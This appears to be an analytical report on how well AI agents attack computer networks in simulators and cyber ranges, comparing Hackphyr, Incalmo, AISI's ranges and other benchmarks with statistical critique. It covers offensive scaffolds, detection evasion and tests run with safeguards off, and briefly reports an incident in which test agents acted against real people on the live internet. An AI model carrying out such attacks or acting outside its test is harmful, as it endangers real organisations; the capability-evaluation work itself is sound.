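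The researchers tested Hackphyr on the small and full networks and on a new one with a second server subnet. There, the attacker has to take over a server in the first subnet before it can reach the second, so the shortest attack takes eight moves instead of five. The table gives win rates without and with the automatic defender. Episodes could last up to 100 moves, which is why the random attacker does better here than in the 60-move results.

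| Attacker | Small network | Full network | Three subnets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% / 83% | 100% / 53% | 82% / 36% |
| Hackphyr | 94% / 60% | 89% / 44% | 50% / 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% / 20% | 30% / 17% | 10% / 7% |
| Zephyr without fine-tuning | 30% / 3% | 24% / 3% | 2% / under 1% |
| Q-learning | 67% / 78% | 59% / 71% | 0% / 0% |
| Random | 41% / 4% | 31% / 3% | 5% / under 1% |

When there was no defender, fine-tuning turned a model that did worse than random choice into one that nearly matched GPT-4 on the small network. The 94% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried 16 combinations of training settings and kept the one that did best on that same network. The 89% on the full network is better evidence, and the 50% on three subnets shows that Hackphyr learned more than one layout.

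The gap between Hackphyr and GPT-4 on the three-subnet network is hard to measure because it is unclear how many episodes GPT-4 played. Each language model reportedly played 150, but no number of wins in 150 gives GPT-4's score of 82.35%. That score could come from as few as 14 wins in 17 episodes, which would give a confidence interval of about 57% to 96%. GPT-4's score of 36.36% with a defender could come from as few as 4 wins in 11, with an interval of 11% to 69%. GPT-4 was probably better than Hackphyr without a defender, but the difference with a defender could easily be due to chance.

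The paper's abstract reports that Hackphyr clearly outperforms Q-learning in complex, previously unseen scenarios. This is true of the three-subnet network, where Q-learning never won despite training there for 50,000 episodes with fixed addresses. But on the other two networks, Q-learning won clearly more often than Hackphyr when a defender was present. Hackphyr had learned its moves from GPT-4, whose prompt did not mention avoiding detection. Hackphyr also tended to scan every network before looking for services, and the defender checks for runs of scans, among other patterns.

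Rigaki and colleagues retrained the model with each part of the data left out in turn and tested it on the full network. Without GPT-4's 113 moves, about 7% of the data, the model never won an episode. It made fewer invalid moves than plain Zephyr (18% instead of 44%) but hardly any more useful ones. Leaving out the 450 examples of valid moves made little difference. That model won 85% of its episodes without a defender and 50% with one, compared with 89% and 44% for the model trained on all the data.

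The valid-move examples may also have contained mistakes. In the one printed in the paper, the task is to list every possible exploit, but the answer lists scans of networks that do not appear in the question. This mismatch remained even though the researchers had checked the examples by hand, so they may have missed other errors too.

Specialised models like Hackphyr were still rare in tests on real software a year later. None of the studies covered by the review *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) used one. According to the review, this is because developers usually don't publish their security-trained models, or publish ones that cannot operate tools. General models were also becoming more knowledgeable. In a February 2025 experiment described in the review, they already knew enough about penetration testing to attack a realistic company network without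 reference material, although their results varied from run to run.

Hackphyr learned by copying GPT-4, so it was unlikely to surpass it. Reinforcement learning rewards results instead, so it could in principle let a model overtake its teacher. Researchers have also used it on language-model attackers. *Advancing LLM-Based Security Automation with Customized Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a similar idea to defence. Its system, SecLoop, summarises attack alerts for a 7-billion-parameter model, which proposes several possible responses. The system tries each response on a separate set of virtual machines, with one program attacking and another defending, and evaluates the results. Because SecLoop chooses defences, its results don't show how much this kind of training would add to an attacker's win rate.

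### Letting small models pick the moves

LLM-BERT, the hybrid attacker in the March 2026 NetSecGame experiments, uses a large model to reason about the situation and much smaller models to choose each move. First, gpt-oss-120b writes an assessment of the situation, as in the first of ReAct's two calls. A classifier with 395 million parameters then takes the prompt and assessment and picks one of the five types of action. A separate small model for each type fills in the details, such as which machine to search.

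Lukáš and colleagues trained these small models on moves that ReAct made on the five training networks. The full training set had 13,109 moves, the same number that made progress in the 890 episodes ReAct won.

On the held-out network, LLM-BERT won 129 of 250 episodes (51.6%), compared with ReAct's 95.1%. On one of its training networks it won 52.2%, and Lukáš and colleagues conclude that the new addresses made very little difference. But its wins averaged 29 moves on the held-out network and only 13 on the training network. That training network was also the one where ReAct had done best, so it may have been easier. A comparison with all five training networks would have been more convincing.

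The main argument for LLM-BERT is cost, which the study did not measure. LLM-BERT calls the large model once per move instead of twice, but it wins less often and its episodes last longer. ReAct averaged 31.2 moves per episode, so for each win it made about

2 × 31.2 / 0.951 ≈ 66

calls to the large model. LLM-BERT averaged 57.7 moves, which gives

57.7 / 0.516 ≈ 112.

The call that LLM-BERT drops is probably the cheaper one, because it only has to produce a single action. So although each move costs less, each successful attack probably costs more.

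The study lists "negative return" as the reason for 110 of LLM-BERT's 121 losses, which describes the score but doesn't explain what went wrong. LLM-BERT also repeated itself much more in the episodes it lost, which is more informative. This may be partly because its training examples included only moves that made progress on the way to a win, so it had little chance to learn how to get out of a dead end.

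Hackphyr won 89% of its undefended episodes on a network of the same size after fine-tuning on only 113 good moves. It played an earlier version of the game, so its result isn't strictly comparable with LLM-BERT's. Still, the two results suggest that the number of examples matters less than the model being trained. Hackphyr is about 18 times the size of LLM-BERT's classifier and could follow instructions before fine-tuning.

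### Trained agents as advisers

In SecurityBot, the language model makes the decisions and reinforcement-learning agents advise it. *Depending on yourself when you should* (Yan, Zhang and Huang, 2024) tested this arrangement with GPT-3.5 in CybORG, an abstract simulator, on a network of 13 machines in three subnets. A simple defender sometimes removed the attacker from machines it had taken. The three advisers had each trained on the same network for about 4,000 episodes, each with a different method (DQN, PPO or A3C).

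The scaffold gradually gives less advice, especially if the model's own choices are earning more reward. If the model repeats a move or its rewards stop growing, the scaffold removes the suspect moves from the model's options and shows it three suggestions instead of one. With PPO as the only adviser, GPT-3.5 consulted it at 62% of early steps and 33% of later ones.

The PPO agent and GPT-3.5 did better together than either did alone. The attacker earns points at every step for the machines it holds, and a fully controlled machine in the most sensitive subnet is worth 100 times as much as an office computer. Alone, the PPO agent quickly targeted the valuable machines, then got stuck repeating one action. GPT-3.5 started slowly because it spread out across the network, but from about step 53 of 100 it earned more per step than PPO.

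SecurityBot did worse with all three advisers than with PPO alone, and only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on its own. The scaffold ranked suggestions by each agent's confidence, and DQN, the weakest adviser, often had the highest confidence. DQN supplied 76% of the suggestions, but GPT-3.5 accepted 5% of them, compared with 35% of PPO's.

Yan and colleagues report reward curves averaged over five runs, not win rates, so it is hard to tell how large or reliable the improvement was. They also used default training settings because they were studying cooperation, not trying to build the best agent. A better-trained PPO agent might not have got stuck, and would then have benefited less from a partner. As in many of these experiments, the advisers had trained on the same network they were helping to attack.

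### Saying what to do instead of how

All these attackers chose from a short list of ready-made actions. On real machines, an attacker also has to find an exploit that works, write the commands correctly and keep control of each machine. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a language model's difficulty comes from these steps.

The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 networks of 22 to 50 virtual machines. They designed 10 by hand, based on real breaches and layouts from earlier research, and generated the other 30 with a program. The attacker had to copy key data out of 10 of the 40 networks and gain full control of key machines in the rest. The networks had no defenders, and all their weaknesses were publicly known. Each attacker had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each network. It succeeded on a network if it obtained at least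 one key asset in at least one trial.

With a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks. Singer and colleagues studied this setup's failures in more detail with three models on some of the hand-designed networks. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of the steps the models tried were irrelevant to any successful route. The models also used incorrect commands for other steps that were relevant. Useless output accumulated in the text they had to read. In one run, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

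The Incalmo scaffold takes most of this work away from the model. The model writes short programs built from five high-level tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, look for information, and copy data out. Conventional software then carries out each task with established security tools. Incalmo also keeps a searchable record of what the attacker has found, suggests routes through the network, and maintains control of captured machines.

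These tasks closely resemble the five types of action in NetSecGame, so Incalmo gives a model on real machines roughly the help that NetSecGame gives every player. This explains how GPT-4 could win every undefended episode on NetSecGame's original networks while newer models were still failing on networks of virtual machines.

With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, including 28 where it succeeded in all five trials. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. However, the success measure is lenient, and even over all five trials, the attacker obtained every key asset on only 9 networks and at least half of the assets on 21. In some trials, the model took one asset and stopped. The three networks where it failed all required scanning from both outside and inside, and the system did not seem to account for the fact that scan results can depend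 on where the scan is run.

Singer and colleagues changed parts of Incalmo in turn on the ten hand-designed networks to find out which mattered most. On three of those networks, they also tried replacing the conventional software with a language model.

| Version | Networks where it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Complete Incalmo, with ten different language models | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
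| Model cannot consult the record or the suggested routes | 1 to 5 fewer |
| No high-level tasks | 0 of 10 with every model |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 plans and also carries out all five tasks | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 plans and also carries out the moves between machines | 3 of 3 |

The high-level tasks seem decisive, but some of the failures without them may come from a new restriction. The version without them limited the model to 19 predefined low-level tasks, and Sonnet 4 did worse with it than with an ordinary command line, where it had at least partly succeeded on two of the ten networks. The last two rows give clearer evidence that carrying out the steps was the hard part, although Sonnet 3.5 had only ten exchanges to complete each task.

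Incalmo's success also depends on whether its library contains exploits for a network's weaknesses. In a June 2025 summary of an earlier version of the study, Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had built some of the tools with these test networks in mind, and that threatening real networks would require new tools. In that version, models using Incalmo fully compromised five of ten networks and partly compromised four more. The figure of 37 out of 40 shows how well Sonnet 4 can plan when it has suitable tools, but a real network could have weaknesses that the tools don't cover.

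### Do newer models still need the help?

Later in 2025, Anthropic tested its models on nine Incalmo networks without the scaffold, giving them only a command line on a Linux machine with standard security tools. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that on five of the networks, no model obtained a key asset. On the other four, Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat earlier models on almost every measure, and it succeeded on one type of network where all the earlier models had failed. Anthropic concluded that specialised scaffolds become less necessary as models improve.

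In January 2026, Anthropic published a more detailed comparison, using a simulated network modeled on the one involved in the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax. Without Incalmo, Sonnet 3.5 searched the attacker's own machine, then stopped before finding the target network, on the grounds that the environment was too restricted. With Incalmo, the same model took data from all 48 databases.

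Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without Incalmo, but in only two of five trials. It found a vulnerable server, recognised a well-known flaw and reached the databases. The published example describes data from "2+" of the 48 databases. Without help, Sonnet 4.5 could do some of what Incalmo did for Sonnet 3.5, though less thoroughly.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, but less directly. In tests by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks by itself. However, the institute's scaffold still condensed the record of each attempt, which helps limit the build-up of useless text that Singer and colleagues found.

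*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, tested Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, on hacking puzzles that people in an earlier study had struggled with even with AI assistance. Using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, Claude Code solved every puzzle in under an hour. It clearly did not need a specialised hacking scaffold, but the puzzles do not require an attacker to keep track of dozens of machines.

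Researchers would have to run the newest models on the same networks with and without Incalmo to find out how much help the models still need. If the gap between 3 networks without Incalmo and 37 with it had nearly closed, the models would have learned to do what Incalmo does. If both scores had risen but the gap remained, a good scaffold would still help as much as before.

### The model or the whole system?

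A score depends on both the model and its scaffold, so some scaffolds can hide differences between models. With the complete version of Incalmo, ten models of very different sizes and ages each succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. Without the high-level tasks, they all scored zero. Neither version is much use for telling strong models from weak ones, but an ordinary command line clearly separated Sonnet 3.5 from Sonnet 4.5 on the Equifax network.

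Using the same simple scaffold each time is therefore a good way to track progress between models, but it may understate what an attacker could do with any one of them. Anthropic concluded from Sonnet 4.5's failure on five networks that the model had a critical gap in its abilities, which significantly reduced the risk it posed. That fairly describes the model with an ordinary command line. But older models using Incalmo had already fully or partly compromised nine of ten such networks, and Incalmo's code is public. An attacker would still need tools suited to the target, so Incalmo's scores don't carry over directly to real companies. Even so, a model's failure with a basic scaffold is only weak evidence that an attacker with a better one would fail too.

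## How have results on the UK institute's test networks changed with each model generation?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's cyber ranges, taking over a small, weakly defended company network in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a much better-secured network in all 12 of its attempts. That change is too large to be due to chance, though several of the smaller differences between models could be. Neither network had security staff responding to the attacks.

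### The Last Ones

The weakly defended network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 hosts in four subnets. The full attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI has tested models on it going back to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

| Model | Attempts with up to 100 million tokens | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
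| GPT-4o | None | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 6 |

GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 each had ten attempts of up to 10 million tokens. That token limit was probably too low for any model to complete the range, because AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model did so with a budget below 30 million. The two models' failures are therefore less informative than those of the six models that came after them. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, later completed the range in one of ten attempts.

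The average number of steps completed rose even before any model could finish. AISI gives averages of 16 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview, announced in April. It charts older models without stating their averages, but Opus 4.5, from November 2025, probably averaged about 11. This estimate is based on a comparison with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 and matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 before stalling. If the estimate is right, the best average roughly doubled in five months, although the steps are not all equally hard.

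A modest improvement in a model's reliability at each step can raise the number of full completions much more sharply than the average number of steps completed. Suppose every step were equally hard and a model had only one try at each. If it succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time, it would complete all 32 steps in 30% of its attempts, because 0.963³² ≈ 0.30. At 98.4%, it would complete them in 60% of its attempts. Real models can retry a step, and they tend to get stuck at particular points, so these figures don't measure Mythos Preview's reliability.

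The first version of Mythos Preview completed the range three times and Opus 4.6 never did, but the difference could be due to chance. If the two models were equally good and the three successes fell at random among their 20 combined attempts, one or the other would get all three about 21% of the time.

The comparison with all the earlier models is more convincing. The six that had up to 100 million tokens made a total of 40 attempts without completing the range. If Mythos Preview had been no better, all three successes would have fallen among its ten attempts only about 0.6% of the time. The newer version's six completions are also clearly better than Opus 4.6's none, since chance would produce that gap only about 1% of the time. But the newer version's lead over the first version, or over GPT-5.5, could easily be luck.

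### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computer systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI could not tell how well it would have handled the industrial ones.

The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 did not complete it. The newer version was a later checkpoint, a copy of the model saved further into its development. AISI points out that a model's abilities can change noticeably without the developer releasing a new model.

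If the first version also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, chance alone would give one version all three successes about 21% of the time. The two ranges combined give stronger evidence, as the newer version would have nine successes in 20 attempts and the first version three. If the successes on each range were split at random, one version would lead by six or more only about 7% of the time. The newer version was probably better, but 7% is just above the 5% threshold that researchers usually apply.

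### What a larger token budget buys

A model's score also depends on how many tokens it may use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a study of this effect that AISI and the security company Irregular published in March 2026. They tested older and newer models on their own collections of shorter hacking tasks, with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older ones gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

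The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. To gain another 25 points, the model would need another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. The pattern must eventually break down because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

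Even at the 50-million limit, AISI's average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Most of the expense of testing comes from repeating many tasks several times. AISI acknowledges that its samples were large enough to show the effect of the budget but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

Irregular suggests judging a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose a model always spends its full budget and succeeds in 5% of attempts with $5, 25% with $15 and 30% with $30. Each success then costs an average of $100, $60 and $100 respectively. With $5, many attempts end too soon, and with $30, more money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who could try again unnoticed would do best with the $15 budget, but a tester who wanted to know the limits of the model's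 ability would need the $30 one.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. In its later study, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed for a task with the time the task would take a skilled person. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens ∝ (human time)ᵏ, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. AISI says a model typically uses millions of tokens to do an hour of human work. The Last Ones fits this fairly well, since it takes a person 20 hours and a model at least 30 million tokens, or at least 1.5 million per hour. A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so a model that fails on one of them may simply have run out of tokens.

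Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by testing whether an exploit succeeded. On a set of healthcare questions, where models had little such feedback, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

### How AISI estimates doubling times

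AISI estimates the pace of progress from its shorter tasks because two ranges are too few to measure a trend. It defines each task's length as the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability, usually 80%.

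To find the horizon, researchers fit a curve in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. A common form is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k controls how quickly its success falls away (it is unrelated to the k in the power law above). If h is one hour and k is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, because 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Its 80% horizon is then a quarter of its 50% horizon. By AISI's estimate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

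AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date to estimate how quickly they double. In November 2025, it estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which would make the horizon 2.8 times as long after a year. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which would make the horizon 5.9 times as long after a year.

The February estimate doesn't depend on any one model. Leaving out any single model changes it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI derives from software tests by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. But each estimate uses only a few models, and the November one used even fewer.

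Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. It is hard to measure how much better, because the tasks had become too easy to show where either model would start to fail. Only six took a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

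The token limit also affects the doubling time. AISI chose a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare old and new models, but acknowledged that this understates what new models can do. When it later used 50 million tokens, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper, and the estimated horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. If a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grew on a 60% steeper trend, it would double every 2.9 months, although the 60% and 4.7-month figures cover different periods.

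The 14-hour estimate is uncertain. The longest task in AISI's collection was 12 hours when it published the earlier trend, so the estimate is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. AISI had said that without the 2.5-million limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The later study used a fitting method that penalizes extreme curves, which can produce an estimate even when a model solves nearly every task, but that estimate then depends partly on the penalty. There is good evidence that horizons have been doubling within months, but the exact number of months depends heavily on how AISI measures horizons.

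### Zero Energy

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they couldn't distinguish between the best models, and it then built several harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker to find.

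The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes separate account systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the network. The company signs or encrypts its internal traffic, runs protective software on its machines and has a dedicated workstation for administrators. The attacker starts on a machine with access to the network but no login details for the company's Windows systems. Its goal is to gain administrator control of the research part, and AISI gave the models no further guidance.

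| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successes | No successes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median time was about three times as long, so the median is a better guide to what an attacker could expect. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

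Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, a split this complete between it and GPT-6.2 Astra would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Sol was also one of two models behind an August 2026 incident in which, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI), agents in a test acted against real people and organisations on the live internet, so its failure on the range doesn't show that it was safe to leave unsupervised. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did not complete AISI's hardest range either.

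Both Astra models succeeded every time, so their success rates don't distinguish them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 64% shorter than GPT-6 Astra's, and its median cost was 61% lower. These differences are large, but medians alone don't show how much individual runs varied, so it is hard to say how much of the gap could be chance.

GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored much lower with a smaller token budget. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its 12 successful runs before they finished, leaving a success rate of at most 50%.

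The models also formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. The range itself may partly explain the change, because a model that can find a planted weakness has less need to do original research. However, Sol had the same need for original research and still failed.

AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not reflect public use. It used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

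A mistake in the set-up of the range's router also helped the models by letting them make connections that seemed to come from inside the network. The models could therefore reach protected systems without first taking over the company's outward-facing machines.

The router mistake let the models bypass an entire layer of the defences, so it is uncertain whether they could have broken into the network as AISI designed it. The result is also weaker evidence about a company that has set up its router correctly. Real networks do contain configuration errors, though, and finding them is part of an attacker's job. If all three models faced the same mistake, it can't explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol failed.

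Some of the company's other protections were incomplete. AISI had turned off a set of Windows security features that did not work well on its virtual machines. The software updates dated from before September 2026, so the machines were more than two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. AISI also notes that the goal was narrow. The models had to gain an administrator's powers over the research systems, which is a serious breach, but they did not have to find valuable research and copy it out.

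The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now use cloud services to manage accounts and security. It had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in a real company. Those systems often help attackers, so some real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy. AISI also thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results.

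The protective software worked automatically, but no person or AI system was there to investigate alerts or shut the attacker out. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took more than 15 hours, which would have given a security team a lot of time to stop it if something had alerted them.

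## Do other tests, and models from other developers, show the same rise?

Other tests also show a steep rise, though usually a less sudden one than AISI saw on Zero Energy. The longest public record comes from Cybench, a widely used set of capture-the-flag puzzles. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models still scored below 25% in late 2024, and the sharp increase came in the second half of 2025. Cybench contains only puzzles, so tests with longer attacks are a better check on AISI's results.

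### The same two OpenAI models on other tasks

Irregular, the security company that had studied token budgets with AISI, also compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. It worked with OpenAI on the comparison, so it was not fully independent, but it used its own tasks instead of AISI's.

In the CyScenarioBench tasks, a model has to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the model must choose between possible routes, keep to the scenario's constraints, and recover when the environment is in an unexpected state. Irregular keeps the scenarios private, so a model is less likely to have been trained on the answers.

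Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that models were solving so much of the established tests that their abilities were getting harder to measure. FrontierCyber uses real, current software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses. The model gets a goal but no hint about where to look. It may have to discover a new vulnerability or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

The comparison also included the Atomic Challenges, 22 short tasks that each test one skill. The table combines the results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

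| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, a difference far too large to be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities that Sol missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. At the same price per token, its successful runs would also have cost much less than Sol's. In one success, GPT-6 Astra ran its own code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. A real attacker would also have to get through that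 layer of protection.

Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The zero success rate on elite challenges may also be less informative than it looks. Irregular does not give the size of each group, but if Sol's 34 solutions were 14% to 17% of the other three groups, those groups had at least about 195 challenges, which leaves at most about 30 for the elite group. Even after 30 failures in 30 challenges, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends to 12%, and it would extend higher with fewer challenges.

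GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of ten long scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Its overall score was 59%, so if that score covers only those ten scenarios, it succeeded in about 66% of its attempts on the nine (59% divided by 0.9). It succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, where Sol never succeeded.

The same increase in ability could explain both results. Full completions of a single network can jump once a model gets past a few difficult steps. CyScenarioBench averages over scenarios that are difficult in different places, so its score rises more gradually. The average is probably the better guide to how much the models improved overall.

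Evasion, the ability to avoid detection, hardly improved. GPT-6 Astra never solved two of the 22 Atomic Challenges, and both must have been evasion tasks, because it succeeded every time on the other kinds of task. There were only a few evasion tasks, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. Still, Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes the company's scoring system for whole scenarios, scores operational security separately because an attacker's abilities can improve independently. AISI's ranges did not penalize models for setting off alarms, so a weakness in evasion might not have affected the results there.

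### Six developers on the same networks

The rise extends beyond OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that some people think Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Claude Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and its release led to no catastrophe. The similar benchmark results mean that the two companies reached a similar level at about the same time, which their matching results on The Last Ones also suggest.

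AgentCyberRange, which Liu and colleagues at Fudan University published in June 2026, compares one model from each of six developers, so it can't show how much any developer's models have improved. Its main advantage is that other researchers can download it and repeat the tests, which they can't do with Irregular's private scenarios.

One half of AgentCyberRange consists of 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities. Of these, 56 were publicly known, 18 had not been made public, and the researchers added the other 36. The attacker gets only an application's address and has to find as many vulnerabilities as it can.

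The other half has eight company-style networks with 156 hosts in total. Of these, 43 are part of an attack route and the rest are decoys. The attacker starts with the address of an entry point and tries to take over as much of the network as possible. An automatic checker confirms each success.

The table shows how often each model succeeded in an average attempt and, in brackets, in at least one of three.

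| Model | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% (28.2%) | 31.7% (43.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% (26.4%) | 15.0% (22.0%) |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% (20.9%) | 13.0% (19.5%) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.2% (18.2%) | 12.2% (19.5%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% (15.5%) | 11.4% (19.5%) |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% (8.2%) | 5.7% (12.2%) |

GPT-5.5 did only slightly better than Opus 4.7 on web applications but solved twice as many network tasks. The network percentages are consistent with 41 tasks in total, with GPT-5.5 solving 18 at least once and Opus 4.7 solving nine. If the test had covered only web applications, the two models would have seemed about equally dangerous.

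All six models did much worse here than the best models did on AISI's ranges, but the scores measure different things. GPT-5.5 used about 37 million tokens per network task, only slightly more than the 30 million that any model has needed to complete The Last Ones. It also had to work out which hosts were worth attacking when nearly three quarters were decoys. Liu and colleagues found that the agents wasted many steps on hosts with no usable weakness, while an experienced tester would have moved on sooner.

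The agents also failed to use what they had already gained. On one network, the intended route ran through an internal wiki containing login details for another system. Agents took over the wiki's server but did not search the wiki systematically, so they never found the rest of the route. PentestGPT-V2, a scaffold designed for penetration testing, failed on the same tasks, which suggests that the general-purpose scaffolds were not the main problem.

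GPT-5.5's success rate on networks rose from 31.7% to 46.3% when it was given a map of the network and a description of its weaknesses. It still failed more than half the time, so finding the weaknesses was only part of the difficulty. On web applications, telling the agents which pages were vulnerable raised success by up to 22 percentage points. GPT-5.5 had found 35% of the vulnerabilities that were two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six interactions away.

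Some of the networks had protective software. Agents could sometimes get around it, but they often left signs that could have alerted a defender. AgentCyberRange leaves out several common kinds of attack, including deceptive emails, attacks on cloud accounts and attacks on the Windows systems that many companies use to manage staff access. Zero Energy's account systems ran on Windows, which is another reason a model's results on Zero Energy and AgentCyberRange could differ.

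### When the tester also built a contestant

In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) combined several kinds of security test, including ten exercises they call cyber ranges. GPT-5 scored 60% on these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a model called alias1 scored 50%, and alias1's predecessor, alias0, scored 30%. Each model had one attempt per exercise, and all the scores are multiples of ten, so GPT-5 was probably ahead by only one exercise.

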